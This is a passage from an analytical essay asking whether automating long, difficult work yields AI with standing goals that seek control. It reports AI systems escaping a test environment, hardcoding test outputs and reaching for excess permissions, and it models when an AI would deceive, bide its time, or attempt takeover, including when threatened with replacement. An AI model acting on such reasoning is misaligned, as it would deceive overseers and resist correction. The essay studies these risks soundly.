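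One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create a lasting agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He granted that his example was a toy case and that the real question was how far it generalizes. Another commenter asked how anyone would prevent people from gradually making a tool more agent-like when each step seems like a good idea at the time. Companies have since done something much closer to this, without a machine suggesting it.

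### The forklift and its driver

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), Boaz Barak accepted that people would build agents and that tools alone might not bring the same economic benefits. But he argued that a model trained to predict text can supply nearly all of an agent's intelligence, while a small amount of further training and prompting supplies the aim. He compared the model to a forklift. An ordinary person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to think of strength as belonging to the person and the forklift together.

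Barak, a computer scientist, estimated that 99.9% of the computing used to build a chatbot like GPT-3.5 goes into the predictor. He argued that the share is so high because developers can run trillions of training steps on fixed data, but not if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. Since many different agents can use the same predictor, he thought a world of many agents with competing objectives was more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though he didn't claim that it would be safer.

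The 99.9% figure describes the models of 2023, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. The share of computing is also a poor guide to which part is in control, since a forklift's driver weighs far less than the forklift but decides where it goes. Still, Barak's point weakens the link between a system earning more and having goals of its own. If a predictor with a thin layer around it earns as much as any other agent, a firm can get those earnings while keeping the aim in a separate part that it can replace. This works better when the aim is in a prompt or a short program than when further training has put it into the network.

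### What autonomy is worth

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated how much growth a society would give up by refusing agents. The report, published by the research organization RAND, compares two extreme futures. In *Tool World*, AI helps people but never fully replaces workers or researchers. In *Agent World*, AI can replace them and firms can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Output in Tool World is

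$$Y = K^{\alpha}(A L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

and in Agent World it is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\big[A(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big]^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is physical capital, $A$ is the level of technology, $L_H$ is the number of human workers and $L_{AI}$ is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of $\omega$ people. Capital's share of output, $\alpha$, is set at 0.35. In Tool World, AI affects output only through $A$, by making human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI also adds workers, and some of these agents do research, which raises $A$ faster. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware society buys and how many agents each unit can run.

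Nobody knows most of these AI quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the model, each covering 2025 to 2045, and drew each uncertain number from a range. For instance, an agent might be worth one to ten workers, and society might spend 0.3% to 10% of its output on computing hardware.

Agent World grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's output was about 3.6 times larger on average, but a minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of that. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be about 65% larger than Tool World after twenty years, which is still a large incentive to choose agents. In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. The results depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware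 can run, and Sytsma had no direct evidence for that number.

The model also assumes that developers have made agents safe, so it gives something like an upper bound on what agents are worth. To make up for the lost growth, Tool World would need to provide safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma considered this a fairly modest threshold if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe.

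But the comparison is between systems that work autonomously and systems that don't, whether or not they have goals. Tool World grows slowly because the model ties it to the size of the human population, and Sytsma called the direction of the result unsurprising for that reason. The kettle firm would belong in Agent World, since it has no employees. Neither equation refers to goals, and $L_{AI}$ counts only workers. The 3.8 points are therefore the difference that autonomy makes, and the model does not address an economy fully automated by systems without goals of their own.

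That loss could be small. If dividing work into bounded services made AI workers 20% less productive than general agents, $\omega$ would fall by a fifth, a minor change in a number that Sytsma let vary tenfold. But nobody has measured the real loss. It might be much larger than 20%, and in a competitive market even a small loss could determine which systems firms buy.

### What companies sell in late 2026

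At its developer event in September 2026, OpenAI announced agents called dots that can "take on ongoing responsibilities" (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes them as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time. Businesses can set up specialist dots for accounting, marketing and legal work, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event. An ongoing responsibility has no natural end, unlike Drexler's example of translating a text, though keeping a company's books is still a task that somebody assigned. On the same day, OpenAI also launched a very tool-like service in which a model picks from a list of preset options in a fraction of a second.

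Customers have adopted agents quickly. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, had 1.6 million users in March 2026 (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). By June it had more than 5 million a week, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast.

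Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that users were also delegating longer jobs. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. OpenAI's employees aren't typical customers, and adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven, but the trend roughly matches the shift from tools to agents that Branwen predicted.

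His prediction about people in the loop has held up too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions that agents took through the company's public programming interface. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong.

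In August, Anthropic stopped asking for approval of each action by default on most of its subscription plans. An automated check now reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of requests, and many seemed not to read them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. They were working in a test environment and may have been more careless than they would be with their own files, but that probably doesn't account for such a large gap. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behavior, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous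 actions would still get through.

The replacement for the human reviewer is fairly tool-like. It only classifies proposed actions, much like the guardrail that LawZero wants to build from its predictor. People also remain useful for reviewing whole plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. The owners of the kettle firm could likewise stop approving steel orders and still read the quarterly plan.

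### What buyers reward

Customers pay for systems that finish the work without help and do what they were asked to do. Neither autonomy nor reliability is a motive to seize control. If an accounting agent locked its employer out of the accounts, its maker would lose customers. So where buyers can see such a motive, the market selects against it.

Customers often see only the finished work. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked it. Without that check, a customer who saw only that the billing access worked would have been satisfied. If developers and customers reward finished jobs and nobody looks at the methods, systems that take more access than they need will tend to do well. Such systems have a habit of gaining control that the customer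 did not ask for, though this falls well short of a motivation to govern anyone.

Autonomous agents also get standing permissions, which a system that wanted control could use. Competition may indirectly favor a desire for control if systems need lasting goals to work reliably for weeks, or acquire such goals from the training that makes them reliable.

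## Does doing long, difficult work require wanting things?

Suppose a town hires an AI system to run the construction of a primary school, with a set of drawings, a fixed budget and two years to finish. The system orders materials, hires subcontractors and deals with problems, such as an unmapped sewer that the diggers hit in the third month. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a system able to finish a job like this must, in one sense of the word, want something. If he is right, automating all work would fill the economy with systems that want things, and takeover would be a more natural worry than the case of the kettle firm suggests.

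In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares observed that the AI of the time was bad at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps and run into obstacles that nobody can fully foresee, and that it showed little behavior that looked like desire. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. In a later review of the essay, Steven Byrnes pointed out that language models weren't trying hard to reach long-term goals by themselves, which reassured people who worried about AI but disappointed investors who wanted a machine that could found and run a company. Developers were working to build what the investors wanted.

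### Why a plan is not enough

Nobody could write a complete plan for the school in advance. Even if each of the 104 weeks could turn out in only two ways, a plan covering every case would need $2^{104}$ branches, or about $2 \times 10^{31}$. In an earlier comment, Soares gave the example of someone doing biological experiments. To replace that person with written instructions, the planner would have to work out what to conclude from every possible result, including results that would overturn the whole way of thinking about the subject. A biologist in the laboratory only has to interpret the results that come in.

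So whatever builds the school has to respond to problems as they come up, in ways that all serve the same end. If the system reacted to the sewer by turning the site into a park, and to a steel shortage by going into the timber trade, the town would never get its school. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Like "propensity", the term describes behavior, not feelings. He borrowed an illustration from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

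Longer jobs demand more of this behavior. Suppose the project runs into 100 separate problems, any one of which would make it fail if left unsolved. A system that solves each problem 95% of the time will finish about 0.6% of such projects, while one that solves each problem 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. Developers who want schools built will therefore select very strongly for systems that get around obstacles.

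Perhaps people could avoid all this by asking a machine for advice and carrying it out themselves. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the dialogue that Soares's earlier comment answered, considers a researcher who plans to inspect a machine's plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. The trouble is that the number of possible plans is enormous and most of them don't work. Soares added that, on a big and messy enough task, an advice machine has only four possible outputs:

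- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time and memory.
- It recommends running some other reasoner on the spot, and people then have to make that reasoner safe.
- It asks for a constant stream of observations and returns one action at a time, often for reasons that nobody can follow.

The first two are useless. In the last, the machine is running the project, whatever people call it. Soares didn't think every hard problem was like this, and he accepted that a huge amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer.

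He also claims in the essay, with what he said was even less argument, that the target a system learns to pursue may not be the one its developers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Those wants produced plenty of descendants until people invented birth control. A system that learned by building schools might likewise want a mix of things that usually accompany finished schools. It would also be extremely good at removing obstacles, including a person trying to switch it off.

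### Drive as a by-product of training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on what training produces. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, one of the book's online supplements, they write that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. Developers don't have to aim for this, because they reward finished work and systems that persist finish more of it.

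One of their examples is o1, which OpenAI trained to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. During a computer security exercise, o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They also cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes wrote code to return the exact values a test expected without solving the problem. That slightly supports the second claim, since the model persistently pursued something close to what its users wanted but not the same.

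Drive can also develop gradually. *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement, starts with a thermostat, which keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. It then describes a digger wasp that inspects her burrow before dragging a cricket inside. When an entomologist kept moving the cricket, she repeated the inspection forty times. A wasp from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every small step from fixed reflexes toward learning and planning makes an animal more successful, so evolution doesn't have to produce all of these abilities at once, and presumably training doesn't either.

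This makes it quite plausible that training for hard tasks strengthens persistence, but how much persistence a given task needs is much less clear. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a simple drug discovery might cure Alzheimer's disease. They think cancer is more likely to need a driven system, and aging more likely still. These are all guesses. It also matters that o1 was still working on the exercise somebody had given it.

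*Resources for Chapter 3* also defines wanting in terms of behavior. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The replies to Soares's original essay are more interesting because most accept the behavioral definition and argue about what follows from it.

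### A planner that takes any destination

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked readers to imagine a system that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" and then to suppose that someone asks it about Y instead. If it answers equally well, it is good at working out which actions lead to which results, and the person asking has supplied the goal. He didn't see why the lack of a complete plan should matter, because people can ask again whenever something changes. The town could ask every Monday what to do next to get the school finished, which would take 104 questions instead of a plan with $2 \times 10^{31}$ branches.

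Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a driver who has memorized the turns for one trip with a driver who has learned the street map and can find a way between any two points. They correctly use this example to show why planning beats memorized rules. It also fits this reply well, because a driver who knows the map can take passengers wherever they choose to go.

Christiano also thought the argument used "want" in two senses. In Soares's sense, a language model wants X if it gets around obstacles after someone has told it to pursue X. The user can change what it wants by typing a different instruction. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't control or find by testing, and showing that a system has the first kind of want is no evidence that it has the second.

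Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different settings may come to want reward itself, or something that has always gone along with it. On this account, the danger depends much more on general competence and on what training rewards than on the length of the tasks. He also argued that each new model provides evidence. AI systems were already getting better at long tasks without showing the kind of wanting people feared, which he thought should make people somewhat less worried.

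One commenter answered a similar point by asking why anybody answers questions. A person can work out how to destroy the world, if asked, without wanting to destroy it, but people answer questions because they want other things, perhaps to be helpful or to win the argument. The commenter thought that an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. The comparison with people is weak here because humans had wants long before they had questions to answer, whereas a predictor like LawZero's would learn to answer without first having any other goal.

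### Long results from short-sighted parts

Suppose somebody wants an AI to achieve something over six months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested having a person review each hour of the AI's work and rate how useful it looks for the six-month objective. Training on those ratings would tend to produce a system that wants to take actions the reviewer will rate highly but has no particular reason to want the six-month result. Greenblatt compared such a system to an employee who thinks only about today's work under a manager who thinks about next year, and noted that companies routinely reach long-term goals this way.

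The town could divide the school project among services in the same way as the kettle firm's work, and the town's engineer or a short program could track the opening date.

Training systems on short-term approval might make them much worse at long jobs, a view Greenblatt thought was consistent, though far from obvious. But training on final results is expensive, even for tasks that take two hours. Short-term approval could also teach a system to flatter its reviewer, just as a planning service might learn to flatter the owners if it were rewarded whenever they accepted its plans.

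Greenblatt argued that people could control the goals of 2023's agents because engineers wrote the prompts and programs that kept the agents on target, and anyone could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. He accepted that both advantages would disappear if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Another commenter expected this to happen, because anyone who trained an agent that way would gain a visible advantage and others would copy them. The shift toward reinforcement learning since 2023 makes Greenblatt's reply less reassuring today.

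### Taking the board away

A chess program plans many moves ahead and beats almost everybody, but it does nothing if its opponent turns the board over, because it doesn't represent the physical board. One commenter used this example to pose a dilemma for Soares. If the program does want to win, then knowing that a system wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the world. If it doesn't, then a system can plan well without wanting.

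Soares had already called chess a mild case of wanting, because the program steers toward checkmate however its opponent plays. Both descriptions are accurate, since the program responds to every obstacle on the board but not to obstacles outside the game. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that although the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, wanted fame and promotion, it would be a mistake to attribute those goals to the machine, which steered the pieces.

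The chess example is weaker evidence about a system that builds a school. A chess program can ignore the room because nothing in the room counts as a move. The construction system has to deal with the town council, the fire inspector, the bank and the neighbors who complain about the noise. Any of them can stop the work, so a competent system has to model them and respond to what they do. As tasks get broader, more of the obstacles are people. It's still possible to limit what a system responds to, but the limit isn't built into the task as it is in chess.

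### First the wanting, then the control

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were arguing against something Soares hadn't said. He agreed that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things. He proposed first establishing that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and then asking whether the wants will be visible and controllable when AI can do such tasks better than people. He thought that wanting came in degrees, that language models already had a little of it when the right prompt and program kept them working, and that later systems would have more.

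This order is sensible and settles a good part of the dispute, since Christiano and Greenblatt both accepted that AI agents could reach long-term goals despite obstacles. But it supports the essay's title without supporting its ending. People become obstacles only if the system keeps pursuing its target after they tell it to stop, and a system that wants to do what its instructions say would stop. Soares's broad definition makes the first claim nearly true by definition, but his alarming conclusion also requires the second claim, about mistaken targets.

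Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap by arguing that obedient, limited wanting is hard to produce. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they say that passivity is "in tension with usefulness", and that it would be difficult to build a system that takes initiative on long tasks but only in the way its user intended. *Can we just make it lazy?* considers a system that does just enough and then stops, and argues that a lazy superintelligence might find it easiest to build a harder-working mind and hand over the job. The underlying reason, according to *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for a planner than pushing a little and knowing when to stop. They draw this lesson from past research and apply it to systems much smarter than people. It deserves some weight, but a system could presumably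 run a building site well without being a superintelligence.

Byrnes agreed with Soares that long-term competence comes with goal-directed behavior, but he didn't think this made disaster inevitable. An AI might want both to finish the job and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict, as it does in many people. Developers might also design the AI's drive so that turning on its users never looks attractive to it. Or people could decline to build such systems. Byrnes thought each of these was difficult, and complained that the essay discussed none of them.

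Nobody in the exchange found a test that both sides would accept. One commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore, and, if that happened, an 85% chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another replied that how to measure "tool-like" was almost the whole disagreement, and that measuring it would take scientific advances nobody had made. The first commenter was willing to let a panel of researchers judge, which seems reasonable. Without an agreed test or judge, each side can treat every longer task an AI completes as evidence for its own view.

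### Assigned goals and standing goals

Another reply is that being able to pursue a goal is different from having one. A person can decide to pursue almost anything for an afternoon without it becoming the point of their life. Similarly, a system might search hard for ways to reach a target whenever a task requires it, without any such target governing everything it does.

An *assigned goal* is one that a system pursues because of its current instructions, so it changes when they do. A *standing goal* is one that the system would keep pursuing if the assignment ended, changed or was never given. Both count as wanting in Soares's sense, and both can involve great persistence. To tell them apart, people have to watch the system across several assignments. Suppose it builds a school, then demolishes one just as efficiently, then keeps a bakery's accounts. Neither building schools nor demolishing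 them can be its standing goal. But if it quietly collected spare money and passwords on all three jobs, it would be pursuing something that nobody assigned. The test isn't foolproof, since a system with a standing goal might hide it and follow instructions until disobeying them served that goal better.

Even people have many goals they don't try to preserve. One commenter compared some of their own wants to an apple pie business, which forms when apple pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without anyone needing to fight to keep it open. Someone replied that the owners only ran the business for money, status or their families, and that those goals do persist. This is probably true of people, but it doesn't follow that an AI must have similar lasting goals behind its assignments, although it could.

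### Which decisions need what?

The school project shows where each kind of goal is useful. These are some of the decisions the system would face:

| Decision | Does it need persistence? | Does it need a stable target? | Does the target have to outlast the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering steel for month 5 | A little | Yes, the drawings and the date | No |
| Moving the foundations to avoid the sewer | A lot | Yes, the same school within the same budget | No |
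| Passing a fire inspection after failing one | A lot | Yes, including the safety rules | No |
| Replanning when the town cuts two classrooms in month 14 | A lot | Only until the town changes it | No |
| Choosing a roof that should last 40 years | A little | Yes, the required lifespan | No, the choice is over once the roof is on |
| Treating subcontractors well enough that they'd come back | Some | Yes, fair terms and prompt payment | Only for an owner who wants more contracts |

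Soares is right about the second column and mostly right about the third. Building a school requires persistence, and building the particular school the town ordered requires a stable target. But the town changes its mind in month 14, and a system that stuck to its original aim would build the two classrooms anyway, which the town would refuse to pay for. A good builder keeps working toward the target through problems like wet ground but revises it when the client changes the order.

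Choosing the roof takes only an afternoon, like writing the kettle firm's thirty-year plan, so it isn't an exception even though it concerns the distant future. The wording of the instruction still matters. If the town told the system to *make sure* the roof lasted 40 years, the system would have a reason to stay involved for decades, and perhaps to object if a later council wanted to replace the building. That would be a very long and unwise assignment, but the goal would still have come from the town.

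The treatment of subcontractors comes closest to a real exception. A builder who hopes for future work has a reason to pay the electricians on time, while a system that cared only about this school might pay them late in the last month. The owners can deal with that by writing payment terms into the instructions, so the system doesn't need to share their interest in future contracts, which outlasts the job.

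So the work itself never requires a goal that outlasts the contract, but training might still produce one. Suppose developers train the system on 10,000 simulated projects and the client never cancels any of them. A system that treats a cancellation letter as an instruction would get exactly the same scores as one that treats it as an obstacle, like the sewer, so training would not favor the safe one. Developers could easily add cancellations to the simulations, and they should, but other cases are harder to distinguish. If the fire inspector refuses to approve the doors, the system is supposed to fix them. Lying to the inspector could also get the doors approved, and might be cheaper. A system could lie, or try to gain power over the inspector, even to achieve an assigned goal that expires in eight months.

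Soares's argument establishes that a system able to build the school will behave, for two years, as though it wants the school built. But this is goal-directed behavior within a task, and nothing in the job requires the system to want anything after it hands over the school. A goal that it carried from one job to the next would have to come from somewhere else, most likely its training, and Soares said he had given the least argument for that part of his case.

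## If a system has goals, will it try to seize control?

Suppose that training did leave the school-building system with a standing goal, such as having as many schools in the world as possible. It would keep this goal from one job to the next, and eventually a town council would get in its way. Most arguments that such a system would try to take control rest on the orthogonality thesis, about which goals an intelligent system could have, and the instrumental convergence thesis, about what it would do to reach them.

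### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom (2012) defended both theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He argued that a system could have any amount of this skill and still want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

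Bostrom argued that even a very intelligent machine might not work out what is morally right and act on it. If moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system could still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. His orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he didn't claim that every combination would be easy to build. The thesis implies that we can't count on intelligence to make a machine kind, but it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely.

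The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that systems with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including a tendency to improve themselves. Bostrom listed five means that would help with a very wide range of final goals, and a system whose goal is to build schools would have a use for all of them. It can't build schools while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a later version that preferred car parks would build fewer schools. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would all help it build more schools.

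Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which Omohundro had used for these tendencies. Most people file a tax return because failing to would interfere with other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Reasons like this depend on circumstances. An agent with reliable advisers may not bother to acquire knowledge itself, since that takes time and effort. An agent might even change its own final goals so that others would trust its promises. And if it has rivals as powerful as itself, seeking more resources may not be worthwhile. Bostrom's most alarming predictions are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could expand easily.

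### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They modeled a system that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next move, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. This is a cut-down version of their example:

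```
Start ── shut down ── Off
   └──── stay on ──── Room A
             └─────── Room B
```

Each of the three endings lasts forever. Suppose they are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, but nobody knows which is worth what. There are six ways to hand out the points:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
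| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six arrangements. In the proof, swapping the points for Off and Room A turns any arrangement where shutting down is best into one where staying on is best. So whatever the three numbers are, shutting down can't be best in more arrangements than staying on.

The full theorem applies the same idea to larger environments. Suppose the futures open to a system if it stays on include a copy of those open to it if it shuts down, with only the states renamed. Then, under some conditions on how the states connect, for any set of rewards, staying on is optimal under at least as many ways of assigning those rewards to states as shutting down is. For example, in the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions, including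 ones unrelated to the game's score, therefore favor staying alive, at least for a system that maximizes its average reward over the long run.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the current state, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the system could collect from that state on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the reward functions the system might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the system has a power of 1/2 when off and 2/3 when on, because when on it can pick the better of two rooms.

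The theorem assumes that the system always finds the best policy and can see the whole state of its world. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal, patient systems would gather resources at the expense of others.

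*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later dropped the assumption that systems act optimally. Its result covers many ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter can point the system at different outcomes. That makes it more relevant to real AI, but it is still a count of possible settings, and the settings developers actually use could be unusual.

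### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Many philosophical critics accept that power is useful but question whether an agent with goals would therefore seek it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources it takes, the chance of failure and the alternatives. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to start by hoarding resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument for power-seeking needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

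Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports a forecast of takeover, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

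He also points out that power in Turner and colleagues' theorem is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, they have to compete for at least some of their power.

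### What can anyone predict about a random goal?

Gallow granted, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked what the agent would probably do. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the rational one, because the agent might care about any difference between them, including which one it did.

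A series of choices gives a different result. Suppose that an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose among many later prizes. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any particular later one, but much less than an even chance of beating them all, so the agent will probably wait. Gallow therefore found a bias toward actions that allow more choices later, which fits the theorem well. He also found biases toward leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, toward preserving one's desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the last of these, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

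He found no general bias toward survival or gathering resources. A bias toward having more choices, for example, would favor a round of Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, because a player who survives gets to choose between the same two options again. Even a real bias may not make an outcome likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say 500,000,000.

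Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, and he too draws their goals at random, though he lets different actions lead to exactly the same outcomes. He proves that if one position offers every prospect that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra prospects extend the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

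No measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with randomly chosen goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A *veto* lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other three. A *boost* lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the veto because it is worth 1 and the boost is worth 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the boost because it is worth 1/2 and the veto is worth 1/3. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

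The prediction gets much stronger as power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying. The thesis predicts relatively little in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power.

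Thorstad doubts that counting possible goals predicts anything about actual agents. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he puts on these four outcomes would favor a crime, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided being a criminal. He also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can enter but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions would then favor Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. If a clever system would instead recognize the trick and avoid Dreamland, then counting states predicts its behavior poorly.

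This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't make shutdown attractive. The system that wants schools would avoid both Off and Dreamland because neither contains schools. It has a reason to stay on because its goal is in the outside world, so the content of the goal matters more than the number of states.

### When would an attempt pay?

Suppose that a system has three possible futures. A successful takeover is worth $S$ to it, a failed one is worth $F$, and carrying on with its work is worth $C$. These values cover everything the system cares about. If an attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, and $S$ is greater than $F$, the attempt is better than working when $pS + (1-p)F > C$, or

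$$p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

This is ordinary expected-value arithmetic, and Tarsney considers a similar choice in which an agent risks a bad outcome for a chance at a more powerful position. The threshold varies enormously with how well the work serves the goal:

| Situation | $S$ | $F$ | $C$ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working serves the goal well | 100 | 0 | 80 | More than 80% |
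| Working serves the goal badly | 100 | 0 | 10 | More than 10% |
| Working already achieves the goal | 100 | 0 | 100 | An attempt never pays |

The system in the bottom row would gain nothing from seizing control, even if it were certain to succeed. Its only goal might be to build the one school the town ordered. The system in the middle row might want schools on every acre of farmland when the town wants three. If the two systems that would gain from seizing control each had a 30% chance of success, only the one with the 10% threshold would try. So even if two systems had the same skills and faced the same defenses, only one of them might be dangerous.

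A system that keeps working may still intend to take over, because continuing to work can preserve the chance to try later. Suppose that a system's work serves its goal badly, and that it has a 30% chance of taking over successfully today but expects a 90% chance in two years. If it loses nothing by waiting, it does better to keep working for now. Bostrom described an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as that produces more digits. It would stop cooperating as soon as destroying humanity would produce more.

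The threshold can also fall suddenly. If the owners of a system with $C=80$ announced that they would replace it next month, carrying on might be worth only 5 to it, and a 6% chance of success would be enough to make trying to seize control worthwhile.

### Which features of a goal matter?

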